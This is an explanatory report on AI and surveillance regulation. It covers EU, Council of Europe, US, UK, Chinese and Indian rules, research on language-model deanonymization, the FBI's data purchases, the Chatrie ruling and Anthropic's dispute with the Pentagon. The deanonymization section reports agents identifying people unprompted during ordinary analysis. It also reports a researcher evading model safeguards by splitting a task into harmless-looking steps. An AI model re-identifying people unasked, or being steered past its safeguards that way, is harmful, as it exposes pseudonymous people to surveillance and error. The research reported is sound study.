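The Act also defines law enforcement to include work done on behalf of the police, so a European force could not avoid the limits on live searches by hiring a private camera network like the one in New Orleans. It is less clear whether the definition would cover a network that scanned faces on its own initiative and then called the police.

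Other clauses favour the police. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but police and border guards may. Nobody may use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion or politics, but the ban does not cover categorising biometric data in law enforcement. In November 2023 France wrote to the Council that police needed to be able to search for someone by a badge or accessory showing a belief, if that person was involved in violent extremism.

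The EU's draft AI Act banned social scoring by public authorities, and the Council's 2022 position extended the ban to private actors. The final Act forbids anyone to rate people on their behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting.

### Impact assessments and the postponed dates

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some users of high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, who will supervise the system and how people can complain, and they must normally send the results to a regulator. The duty applies only to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city that uses software to rank job applicants must do an assessment, while a supermarket that uses the same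 software need not, though it must tell applicants that it is using the software.

The high-risk rules in the European Union's AI Act do not yet apply to governments or companies. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and its rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The high-risk rules were due to start the same day, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week earlier and postponed them because technical standards were late. Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or migration, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

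The postponement makes an older difference between public and private use more important. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. The supplier can also keep selling new units of the same model, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary. But anyone who supplies such a system to public authorities, or uses one there, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A bank could run an old credit-scoring program indefinitely, while a benefits office would have to bring its old one up to standard or replace it.

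The Omnibus also added bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The bans cover both government and commercial use, but authorities have a defence if they generate child sexual abuse material to investigate crime where national law permits it.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Article 3 requires each state to apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, the state must address the risks either by applying the treaty's obligations directly or by taking "other appropriate measures" (European Commission proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor). Vladislava Stoyanova of Lund University connects this split to the setting in which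 governments negotiated the treaty (Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The default follows the tradition that international human rights law binds states.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records how signatories have chosen to cover private actors. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's obligations to them, and the EU declared that it would do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. By October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only the EU had ratified it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so all three are still missing and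 the treaty is not yet binding.

The convention does not require states to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. Its first draft had covered national security questions. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament meeting shows facial recognition still at the center* describes a 2022 document in which the Czech government, which then chaired the Council of the EU, suggested dropping them to align the convention with the AI Act. In its decision to join, the EU told the Commission not to take any position on national security AI at meetings of the convention's members, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

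States that join the new treaty must still respect human rights law when they use AI for security. Vogiatzoglou notes that the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. The new treaty therefore requires less of intelligence services than the Convention does.

### Washington's rules for itself

The United States has no general federal AI statute, and most of its federal AI rules are instructions from the president's staff to the agencies. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-24-10. It required agencies to test AI that affected people's rights or safety, assess its impact, monitor it and stop using it if it fell short. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to adopt a shorter list of safeguards for "high-impact"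 AI. The new list keeps testing, human oversight and a way to appeal, but drops separate duties to check for discrimination and let people opt out.

Both memoranda bind agencies that use AI, whoever built it. They affect companies only through contracts to supply those agencies. If the Department of Veterans Affairs uses a program to decide which patients need urgent care, it must test the program and let people appeal, but neither memorandum requires this of a private hospital that buys the same program. Neither covers national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual safeguards.

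In October 2024, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 covered the national security systems that earlier rules had left out. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policies, classes the memorandum as applying mainly to government. A companion framework forbade security agencies to use AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights, or to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone. It also barred them from removing human control over the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. The memorandum told the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to arrange testing of companies' advanced models before release, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but companies could choose whether to take part.

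Some of these prohibitions resembled Europe's, but they applied to exactly the agencies that Article 2(3) leaves out. President Trump rescinded Memorandum 25 in June 2026 and replaced it with another directive, NSPM-11. Memorandum 25 shows that a government can write detailed AI limits for its own security services. But limits set by presidential directive are weak, because the next president can withdraw them without a vote in Congress.

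### Texas, California and New York

Texas passed the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Some of its bans apply to everyone, such as the one on building AI to encourage suicide. Two apply only to state and local government, which may not use AI for social scoring. They also may not use it to identify people from biometric data or images gathered online without consent, if doing so would infringe those people's legal rights. European governments had widened their ban on social scoring beyond public bodies, but Texas did not.

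An older Texas law, however, requires companies to get consent before capturing a biometric identifier, such as a face scan, for a commercial purpose, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion to settle a case under it. The 2025 Act's bigger weakness is enforcement against the state, because only the attorney general can sue under it, and the same office normally defends Texas agencies in court.

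California's SB 53, also from 2025, instead binds only developers. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year. These must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A violation can carry a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble California's law, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

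California's SB 53 has two federal exceptions. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. For example, if the Pentagon ordered a classified version of a model under a contract that barred the developer from revealing how it failed in testing, the developer would not have to report those failures to California, even if the law otherwise required it. A federal agency can therefore exempt a developer from part of a state safety law through the terms of a contract. Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether any agency has done so, because they cannot read classified contracts.

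On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws (listed as "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI" on the White House web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*). It told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and officials to draft a federal law overriding them. The order did not itself override any state law, which only Congress or a court can do. The draft was not to override state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. Under such a law, Texas could still restrict its own agencies' use of AI, while California would lose its power over developers.

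### The United Kingdom, China and India

Britain chose not to copy the EU's general act, but it does require its intelligence services to have a warrant to keep and examine a bulk personal dataset, meaning a file mostly about people of no intelligence interest. The requirement, in Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, applies whether the service bought the file, was given it or took it in secret. American critics of data purchases have long wanted such a rule. A minister issues the warrant and a senior judge must approve it. Since 2024 the services have had a lighter procedure for data in which people have little expectation of privacy. Part 7 does not cover the police, who follow data protection law.

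China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a company or ministry that uses a model only internally. China's 2021 privacy law does bind state bodies, which must stay within their legal powers, but they need not tell people about data collection when doing so would interfere with their duties. The 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist intelligence work, so strict rules on Chinese companies do little to keep data from the state.

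India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has the widest exemption of these. Section 17(2) lets the central government exempt any state agency it names, for reasons that include security and public order. The exemption also covers the central government's use of any data an exempt agency passes on to it. Under the government's 2025 rules, most of the duties on companies start in May 2027.

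| Law | Clause | Government | Companies | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Art. 5, live face recognition | Police barred, with exceptions | Outside the clause; data protection law applies | National security and military uses |
| EU AI Act | Art. 27, impact assessment (from December 2027) | All public bodies | Public services, credit scoring, life and health insurance | National security and military uses |
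| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | Art. 3 | Bound | Each state chooses how | National security, defence |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Safeguards for high-impact AI | Federal agencies | Only through contracts | National security systems |
| US Memorandum 25 (rescinded) | Banned uses | Security agencies | Voluntary testing | Civilian agencies |
| Texas AI act | Social scoring, biometric identification | State and local bodies | Outside both clauses | Federal agencies, public universities |
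| California SB 53 | Safety plans, incident reports | Not bound | Large developers | Conflicts with federal contracts |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety plans, incident reports | Not bound | Large developers | Academic research |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act | Part 7, bulk datasets | Intelligence services | Not bound | Police |
| China's generative AI rules | Art. 2 | Public services only | Public services only | Internal use |
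| India's data protection act | Section 17(2) | Bound unless exempted | Bound | Any agency the government names |

### One product, two customers

Most AI companies that sell to armies also sell to everyone else, so they need to know which rules apply to each use. Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that finds a face in recorded video. If its only customer is an intelligence service, the AI Act does not apply. If the service later lends the software to police looking for burglars, the Act applies, and the police must make sure the software complies. If the company sells to both the service and the police from the start, it must meet the Act's requirements for the product, but the service can still use it without the duties the Act places on users. If an army buys the civilian version and modifies it, the army's use is exempt.

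Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers in this position to build at least two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. The Act does not seem to require this, since an intelligence service can use the compliant version. A company needs a second version only if its security customer wants something the Act forbids or finds the paperwork intolerable. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that a product made solely to avoid the Act would be profitable. She is probably right about small suppliers, but a large defence contractor with one rich customer has less reason to care about the civilian market.

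The EU AI Act is less clear about general-purpose models. Its national security exclusion, Article 2(3), mentions only AI systems, meaning finished applications. The exclusion for scientific research, three paragraphs later, covers "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters knew how to exempt models. A developer that sells the same language model to a bank and a defence ministry therefore seems to have to meet the duties for general-purpose models, such as documentation and, for the most capable ones, safety testing. What the ministry builds on the model is exempt. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a model trained for one ministry and never offered to anyone else, and a court might well decide that the state's responsibility for national security puts such a model outside the Act.

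Police would most likely get around the EU AI Act's rules by obtaining results from an exempt agency. Police in San Francisco asked a neighbouring force to run face searches that they could not run themselves. A European force could similarly ask its national intelligence service, which may use live face recognition without the approval that Article 5 requires. The Act covers foreign AI systems when someone uses their output in the EU, but it has no equivalent provision for output from an exempt domestic agency. Under the preamble, a national security system does fall under the Act when someone uses it for law enforcement, and a judge could decide that running a search for the police is such a use. But the judge would first have to learn of the search, which the Act does not require the agency to register or report.

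### Are the exemptions justified?

Officials defend the exemptions partly on grounds of secrecy. If an intelligence service had to list its software in a public register, its targets could find out what to avoid. That is a good reason to keep the register closed, but not to exempt the service from every rule. Under the AI Act, police register sensitive systems in a section the public can't see, and the annual reports on live face recognition leave out operational details. The same arrangement could have covered intelligence services, with security-cleared inspectors reading the entries.

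The argument from the EU treaties is stronger, but it explains only why the EU should not write the rules. Member states kept control of national security, and the EU cannot take it over by regulating software. A national parliament is still free to write its own rules, as Britain's did for bulk datasets, and the argument does not apply to exemptions in India or the United States.

Defenders also point to existing oversight. The Act's preamble treats international law as the better framework for lethal force, and many intelligence services answer to parliamentary committees or special courts. By Vogiatzoglou's reading, data protection law still applies when a security service uses personal data that a company first collected. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that it was wrong to conclude "that because there are exceptions then things are allowed", because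 national constitutions still protect people.

Objections to the national security exemptions are mostly about where their boundary lies. The Court of Justice separates national security from ordinary public security by how serious and immediate a threat is, but terrorism can count as either. A search for the same suspect might be reviewed by a judge if the police conduct it, but by nobody outside the service if intelligence officers do. *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), reviews court rulings on the term "national security" and concludes that governments can easily stretch it and do so to avoid scrutiny of their AI. ECNL campaigns against the exemptions, and its conclusion is hard to test because the uses in question are secret.

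In 2025 Hungary's government made taking part in Pride events an offence and used face recognition against protesters, a use that may breach Article 5 of the EU AI Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*. Campaigners asked the European Commission to take Hungary to court. Hungary had not invoked the Act's national security exemption, so a government may not need the exemption if it expects slow enforcement.

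Slow enforcement also weakens the argument that existing oversight is enough. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told the reporters that regulators mostly step in after a violation, and that public-sector AI often affects people who can't complain or don't expect to be taken seriously.

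## Language models and bought data, 2025 to 2026

While bills to restrict government purchases of data stalled in Congress, language models made the data more revealing. Older software such as ChoicePoint's AutoTrackXP needed a shared name or number to link two records, but a language model can link them using what people write. If someone posts in a diabetes forum, praises Portland's food carts and mentions designing aircraft parts, the model can infer a health condition, a city and a profession, then search the web for people who fit.

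### Putting names to accounts

On 4 December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI had conducted with professionals about their work, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 125 interviews with scientists and had a model pick out those that described published research, which left 24. A second model with web search looked for the publication behind each interview and rated its own confidence. It gave seven matches the top rating, and Li upheld six after checking them by hand. Some of the matched publications were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The models' safeguards did not stop Li, who split the task into steps that looked harmless.

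Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publication and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Participants may have understood it differently, since the script for the general workforce interviews included a promise that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested a larger group of 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web links and usernames, and an agent then searched the web for the author. The agent named the right person 226 times and the wrong person 25 times, and gave no name 86 times. It correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost $1 to $4.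 On 33 of the science interviews, the same method named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct.

The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are probably easier to find than most pseudonymous users, because they are not hiding. They also searched in reverse, starting with the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people and looking for their Hacker News accounts among about 89,000. For each profile, software selected the 100 accounts closest in meaning, and stronger models then chose one or none. At 99% precision, this method found 45% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

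People who have written more are much easier to match across profiles. In a third test, Lermen and colleagues took Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's posts into two profiles, and tried to match the profiles. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users whose profiles had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

Location records are closer to what agencies buy. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) tested AI agents on simulated location traces based on volunteers. The agents identified 72% of the people whose traces pointed unambiguously to one person, and each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. The absence of names, which ICE's lawyers relied on, matters less if software can identify people for a couple of dollars.

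Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes linked records to individuals while doing ordinary analysis that did not call for it. A rule against requesting someone's identity without approval would not cover these cases.

| Test | People | Correctly identified | Precision | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, science interviews | 24 | 6 (25%) | 86% of top-rated matches | Under $0.50 |
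| Lermen and colleagues, science interviews | 33 | 9 (27%) | 82% | $1–4 |
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News | 338 | 226 (67%) | 90% | $1–4 |

### A million profiles

If an agency ran the Hacker News method on a million pseudonymous profiles, it would pay between $1 million and $4 million, roughly what Customs and Border Protection spent on its 2020 renewal with Babel Street. At the same success rates, the agent would name about 669,000 people correctly (226/338) and 74,000 wrongly (25/338), and would give no name for nearly all the rest. At ten minutes per name, checking the results would take about 60 staff a full year.

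Most groups of a million people would be harder to identify than Hacker News users who advertise their employers. If only 100,000 people in such a group had left enough public traces to be found at the same rate as those users, the agent would name about 67,000 correctly. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to harder profiles. If it did, the agent would still name about 74,000 people wrongly, and more than half of its answers would be false.

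An agency could avoid most of these errors by keeping only the strongest matches. In another Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system would find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. In a million accounts, 100 would have a match, and the system would identify nine of them correctly and give one wrong name.

That estimate is less reliable than it appears. One wrong name in a million accounts implies a false-match rate of about one in a million, but the test had only 5,000 accounts without a match, too few to measure a rate that low. If the true rate were one in 5,000, the test could easily have missed it, and the system would produce 200 wrong names in a million accounts, alongside the nine right ones.

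The same million attempts on location traces would cost $2.24 million. With 10,000 agents running at once, they would take a little over a day.

### Confident mistakes

The easiest way to sort good matches from bad is to use the model's own confidence rating. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested how far those ratings can be trusted. They had a model write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit, so the correct identities were known. They then tried 15 set-ups of commercial models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best five identified 47% to 48% of the interviewees, though a model could offer several names for each. For six set-ups with web search, the share of names that were correct rose from 18–45% to 89–97% when only high-confidence names were counted.

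But the confidence ratings meant different things from one model to another. Names that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated "high" were right 44% of the time, compared with 97% for "very high". Without web search, DeepSeek-V4 Flash gave one of the two top ratings to 60% of its names, up from 15%, while the precision of its "very high" names fell from 99% to 55%. Accuracy also depended on who the target was. Across all the models, 90% of high-confidence names were right for professors but only 48% for actors, whose credits overlap with those of many colleagues. An agency that tested its software on academics would get a misleading idea of its accuracy on other people.

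Wen and Li also searched for the identities of the people in all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews. The search produced high-confidence names for 72 interviewees, but only 42 of the names held up when they repeated it up to four times. A different method added one match, bringing the verified total to 43 people, or 3.4% of the interviews. At that rate, a million similar interviews would yield about 34,000 identifications, compared with 669,000 at the Hacker News rate.

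The intelligence agencies' advisory panel had recommended masking information about Americans in bought data, but masking names would probably do little. Wen and Li took a sample of interviews that at least one model had solved and removed names and other obvious identifiers. At least one model still identified 85% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but an analyst could no longer trust the text.

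False matches are especially worrying when an agency buys data instead of applying for a warrant, because no magistrate is there to ask how it arrived at a name. A person whom software has wrongly linked to an account may also never learn that anyone looked.

### The FBI and Homeland Security

On 18 March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden asked FBI Director Kash Patel to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel answered that the bureau "uses all tools" and that it bought commercially available information in keeping with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, according to FedScoop (2026). Compliance with that Act is limited reassurance, because the part of it known as the Stored Communications Act does not generally stop a broker from selling such data.

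The Washington Times (2026) reported Patel's answer as confirmation that the FBI buys location data, and as a reversal of what his predecessor, Christopher Wray, told Congress in 2023. Patel did not specify which kinds of data the bureau buys. But he was answering a question about location data and declined to rule out buying it, so the newspaper's reading is reasonable. He also said the purchases had produced "valuable intelligence".

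TechSpot (2026) reported that Wyden called buying data without a warrant an "end run around the Fourth Amendment" and said it was particularly dangerous now that AI can comb through so much private information. Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases. Uren (2026) wrote in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash* that the risk of abuse had been theoretical but now felt more immediate.

The Department of Homeland Security has been buying analysis software as well as data. In April 2025 ICE gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help choose people for deportation and track departures. That September ICE signed a $5.7 million deal for software from Zignal Labs, which says its AI analyses more than eight billion social media posts a day. ICE also bought two tools from the surveillance company Penlink. Webloc searches phone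 locations, and Tangles gathers a person's social media and other online traces.

Public contract records list the price and supplier, but not how many people the software has profiled or how often it was wrong. The purchases show that ICE now has both bulk location data and tools for analysing what people post, but they don't show that it has run an identity search like the ones in the experiments.

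### Two hours of location data

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Justice Department argued that looking at a short stretch of someone's location data was not a search. Police had used Google's records to find Okello Chatrie near a robbed credit union, and the data on him covered two hours. *Carpenter* had settled only that looking at seven days of data was a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five members of the Supreme Court, rejected any exception for short periods.

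Kagan wrote that two hours of location data can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer, and that police can pick a place first and then see who came. The officers in *Chatrie* had received records of people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital. The Court had never made protection depend on how much the police learned, and in *Katz* the FBI had only 18 minutes of recordings. Kagan also thought the small size of the request was misleading, because police were choosing their two hours from a complete record of everyone's movements. A time limit would also be hard to apply. If six hours were unprotected, an officer might ask for the morning's records and then for the afternoon's, leaving a half-hour gap between the two periods.

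The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, arguing that Chatrie had chosen to share his movements with Google by switching on Location History, an optional feature. Kagan replied that almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending email, requires them to switch something on or sign up for it. Google's record was also more revealing than the one in *Carpenter*. It placed a phone within about 20 metres, roughly 720 times a day, while Carpenter's phone company had logged him about 101 times a day within a much larger area. Users also consulted Google's record as a journal, to remember a restaurant or a holiday.

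Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but his test would have been whether police had searched Chatrie's property. He thought they had, since Google's terms called the data the user's information and let Chatrie edit, export or delete it. He reasoned that a driver who leaves car keys with a valet still owns the car, and he saw no reason to treat a digital diary differently.

Justice Alito dissented. He objected to deciding the case, arguing that the ruling would not help Chatrie and that Google had already made the technique obsolete. On the merits, he argued that Google, like the bank in *Miller*, had collected the information for its own business with the customer's agreement. He added that two hours around a public building revealed far less than the months of records in *Carpenter*, and that most Google users manage without Location History. He also renewed Kennedy's objection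 in *Carpenter* that police can still get card records without a warrant, though these can show a person's doctors, donations and religion. Justice Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but wrote separately that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements. Justice Thomas joined only Alito's objection to deciding the case.

The comparison with card records is the hardest for the majority to answer, and the ruling makes it harder by protecting even two hours of someone's movements.

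### Whether a purchase is now a search

None of the opinions in *Chatrie* discusses buying data, and Kagan's wording supports both sides on whether a purchase is a search. She writes that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information", but elsewhere she calls it a search when they "acquire" or access it.

The argument that a government purchase of location data is a search is stronger after *Chatrie* than it was after *Carpenter*. *Chatrie* covers app data, which is what brokers sell, and sets no minimum period, so courts no longer have to decide how many location points add up to a search. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) described the central issue as access to a few hours of data from a company that builds smartphone apps. An officer who uses a broker's database to look up one phone's movements over an afternoon sees much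 the same thing as the officers in *Chatrie* did. Kagan also rejected the idea that ordinary phone use amounts to sharing private information that companies can then freely pass on to the government.

Defenders of warrantless purchases now rely mainly on the seller's consent, since Google acted under a warrant and a broker sells willingly. They can add that Google promised to protect Location History from unauthorised disclosure, whereas many app users accepted terms that allowed sharing. People who know their data is for sale may also have less reason to expect privacy in it. The Court has not said that any of these arguments applies to location data.

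Gorsuch's approach might not help people whose data a broker holds. Few of them can edit or delete that data, so their claim to own it would be weaker than Chatrie's.

Court rulings on location data may not affect most of the text that language models process. Public posts have little Fourth Amendment protection because the people who wrote them chose to publish them, even under a false name. If police use software to identify a writer from those posts, they learn something the writer tried to hide without opening anything the writer kept private. *Chatrie* does not address this, and a warrant rule limited to location records would not either.

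### Montana, Congress and Section 702

In 2025 Montana became the first state to bar its government from buying a wide range of personal data without legal process. The law, Senate Bill 282, covers the contents of electronic communications, precise location and other sensitive data, such as information on health or religion. It also covers pseudonymous information, which matters more now that language models can identify the people it describes. Police can still get the data with the owner's consent, a warrant or an investigative subpoena, which requires less justification than a warrant.

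Montana's law does not bind federal agencies or private buyers. The FBI could buy records about people in Helena that the city's police could not, and pass on what it found to them. Nobody has published counts of Montana agencies' purchases from before and after the law, so the law's leakage rate can't be calculated.

After Patel's testimony, Wyden urged his colleagues in Congress to pass the Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill that would restrict data purchases and other warrantless surveillance. Its supporters have tried to use the periodic renewal of Section 702 of FISA as leverage. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and critics want a warrant before officials search the collection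 for an American's communications.

Congress postponed the expiry of Section 702 several times in early 2026. On 10 June, Guariglia (2026) argued in *The 702 Ultimatum* that Congress should not renew it without a warrant requirement. Another temporary extension then failed with opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

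Collection under Section 702 continued after the lapse. McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that a federal court authorises it for a year at a time, and the law lets it continue until the authorisation ends. Companies still had to hand over communications. This weakened the reformers' position, because the government could wait. Some lawmakers feared that a company might stop cooperating and go to court, though people on all sides expected such a challenge to fail. Supporters of renewal worried about losing the collection, since the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702.

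An authorisation in force on 12 June 2026 can last until June 2027 at the latest, so in December 2026 the lapse may still have had little effect on what the agencies collect. Bills have less time, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

### Everyone else can still buy

Opponents of a warrant rule object that it would bind American agencies while foreign states and private buyers kept their access. The re-identification experiments strengthen this objection. Two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's tests used open-weight models from Chinese companies, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. A foreign intelligence service could run these models on its own computers, where no American company could refuse the request or notice a million searches. The 2024 law against selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign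 adversaries may slow it down, but the law does not cover public posts.

The objection does not justify letting the FBI search the same data freely, because the bureau can ask a judge first, and *Chatrie* left in place an exception for emergencies. If the FBI needs to know what a foreign service could learn about American soldiers, Congress could permit purchases for that purpose without letting agents look up suspects in ordinary cases. The objection better supports restricting the brokers, as Gilmore proposed.

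A ban on buying data could still leave agencies free to buy conclusions drawn from data. A company could run a language model over public posts and sell police only the likely name of an account's owner. The 2024 House bill covered customer records and illegitimately obtained information, so it might not have covered a name inferred from public posts.

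## AI companies' limits on military use, 2018 to 2026

Companies that make language models often restrict what customers may do with them. Their usage policies are contract terms that can forbid things the law allows, such as using a model to track people through purchased location data. When the customer is an army or an intelligence agency, the policy can restrict the government more than Congress or the courts do. But the customer can switch to another supplier, and the company can change its policy at any time.

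### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the software. In spring 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to end the work, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", though Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

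Maven continued without Google, and Palantir took over much of the work. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines drone, satellite and other data to help commanders find targets. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract for the system worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

These sums can't give a meaningful leakage rate. Google's contract was worth at least $15 million at first and Palantir's 2024 contract alone was worth $480 million, which would imply a rate of up to 3,200%. Most of that growth would have happened even if Google had stayed, because the Pentagon was buying far more AI by 2024. Leaked emails show that people at Google had expected the Maven work to grow to as much as $250 million. Google's exit changed who did the work, but nothing public suggests that it stopped the military from doing anything it wanted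 to do with drone video.

In February 2025, Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance, which were less than seven years old, from its principles. No customer or regulator had a right to object, because Google had not made the pledges to anyone in particular.

### Two bans in Anthropic's contract

The fullest public record of how an AI company's usage policy applied to the military comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one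 and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision.

The Pentagon raised no recorded objection to these terms for about two years. Its security agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

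Anthropic could enforce either ban only through its contract. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. If an officer had used Claude to search purchased records on millions of Americans, Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone had told the company.

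### The refusal

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction first. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a system for any lawful purpose, even one the vendor's usage policy prohibits.

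Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the ban on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given the harm a mistake could do. Anthropic defended the surveillance ban by arguing that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that lawmakers had not written existing law with this in mind. As models improve, the reliability argument should weaken and the surveillance argument should get stronger.

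Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, complained that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a ban. No commander would want to depend on such a call. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in military decisions.

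Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that treats a supplier as a danger to national security and shuts it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might treat the company as indispensable and force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

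Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal papers on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had finished the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close".

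### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, grew out of concern in 2010 that foreign powers would tamper with defence technology. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies to federal agencies generally. On 9 March, Anthropic filed separate lawsuits over the use of each law, in different courts.

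| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
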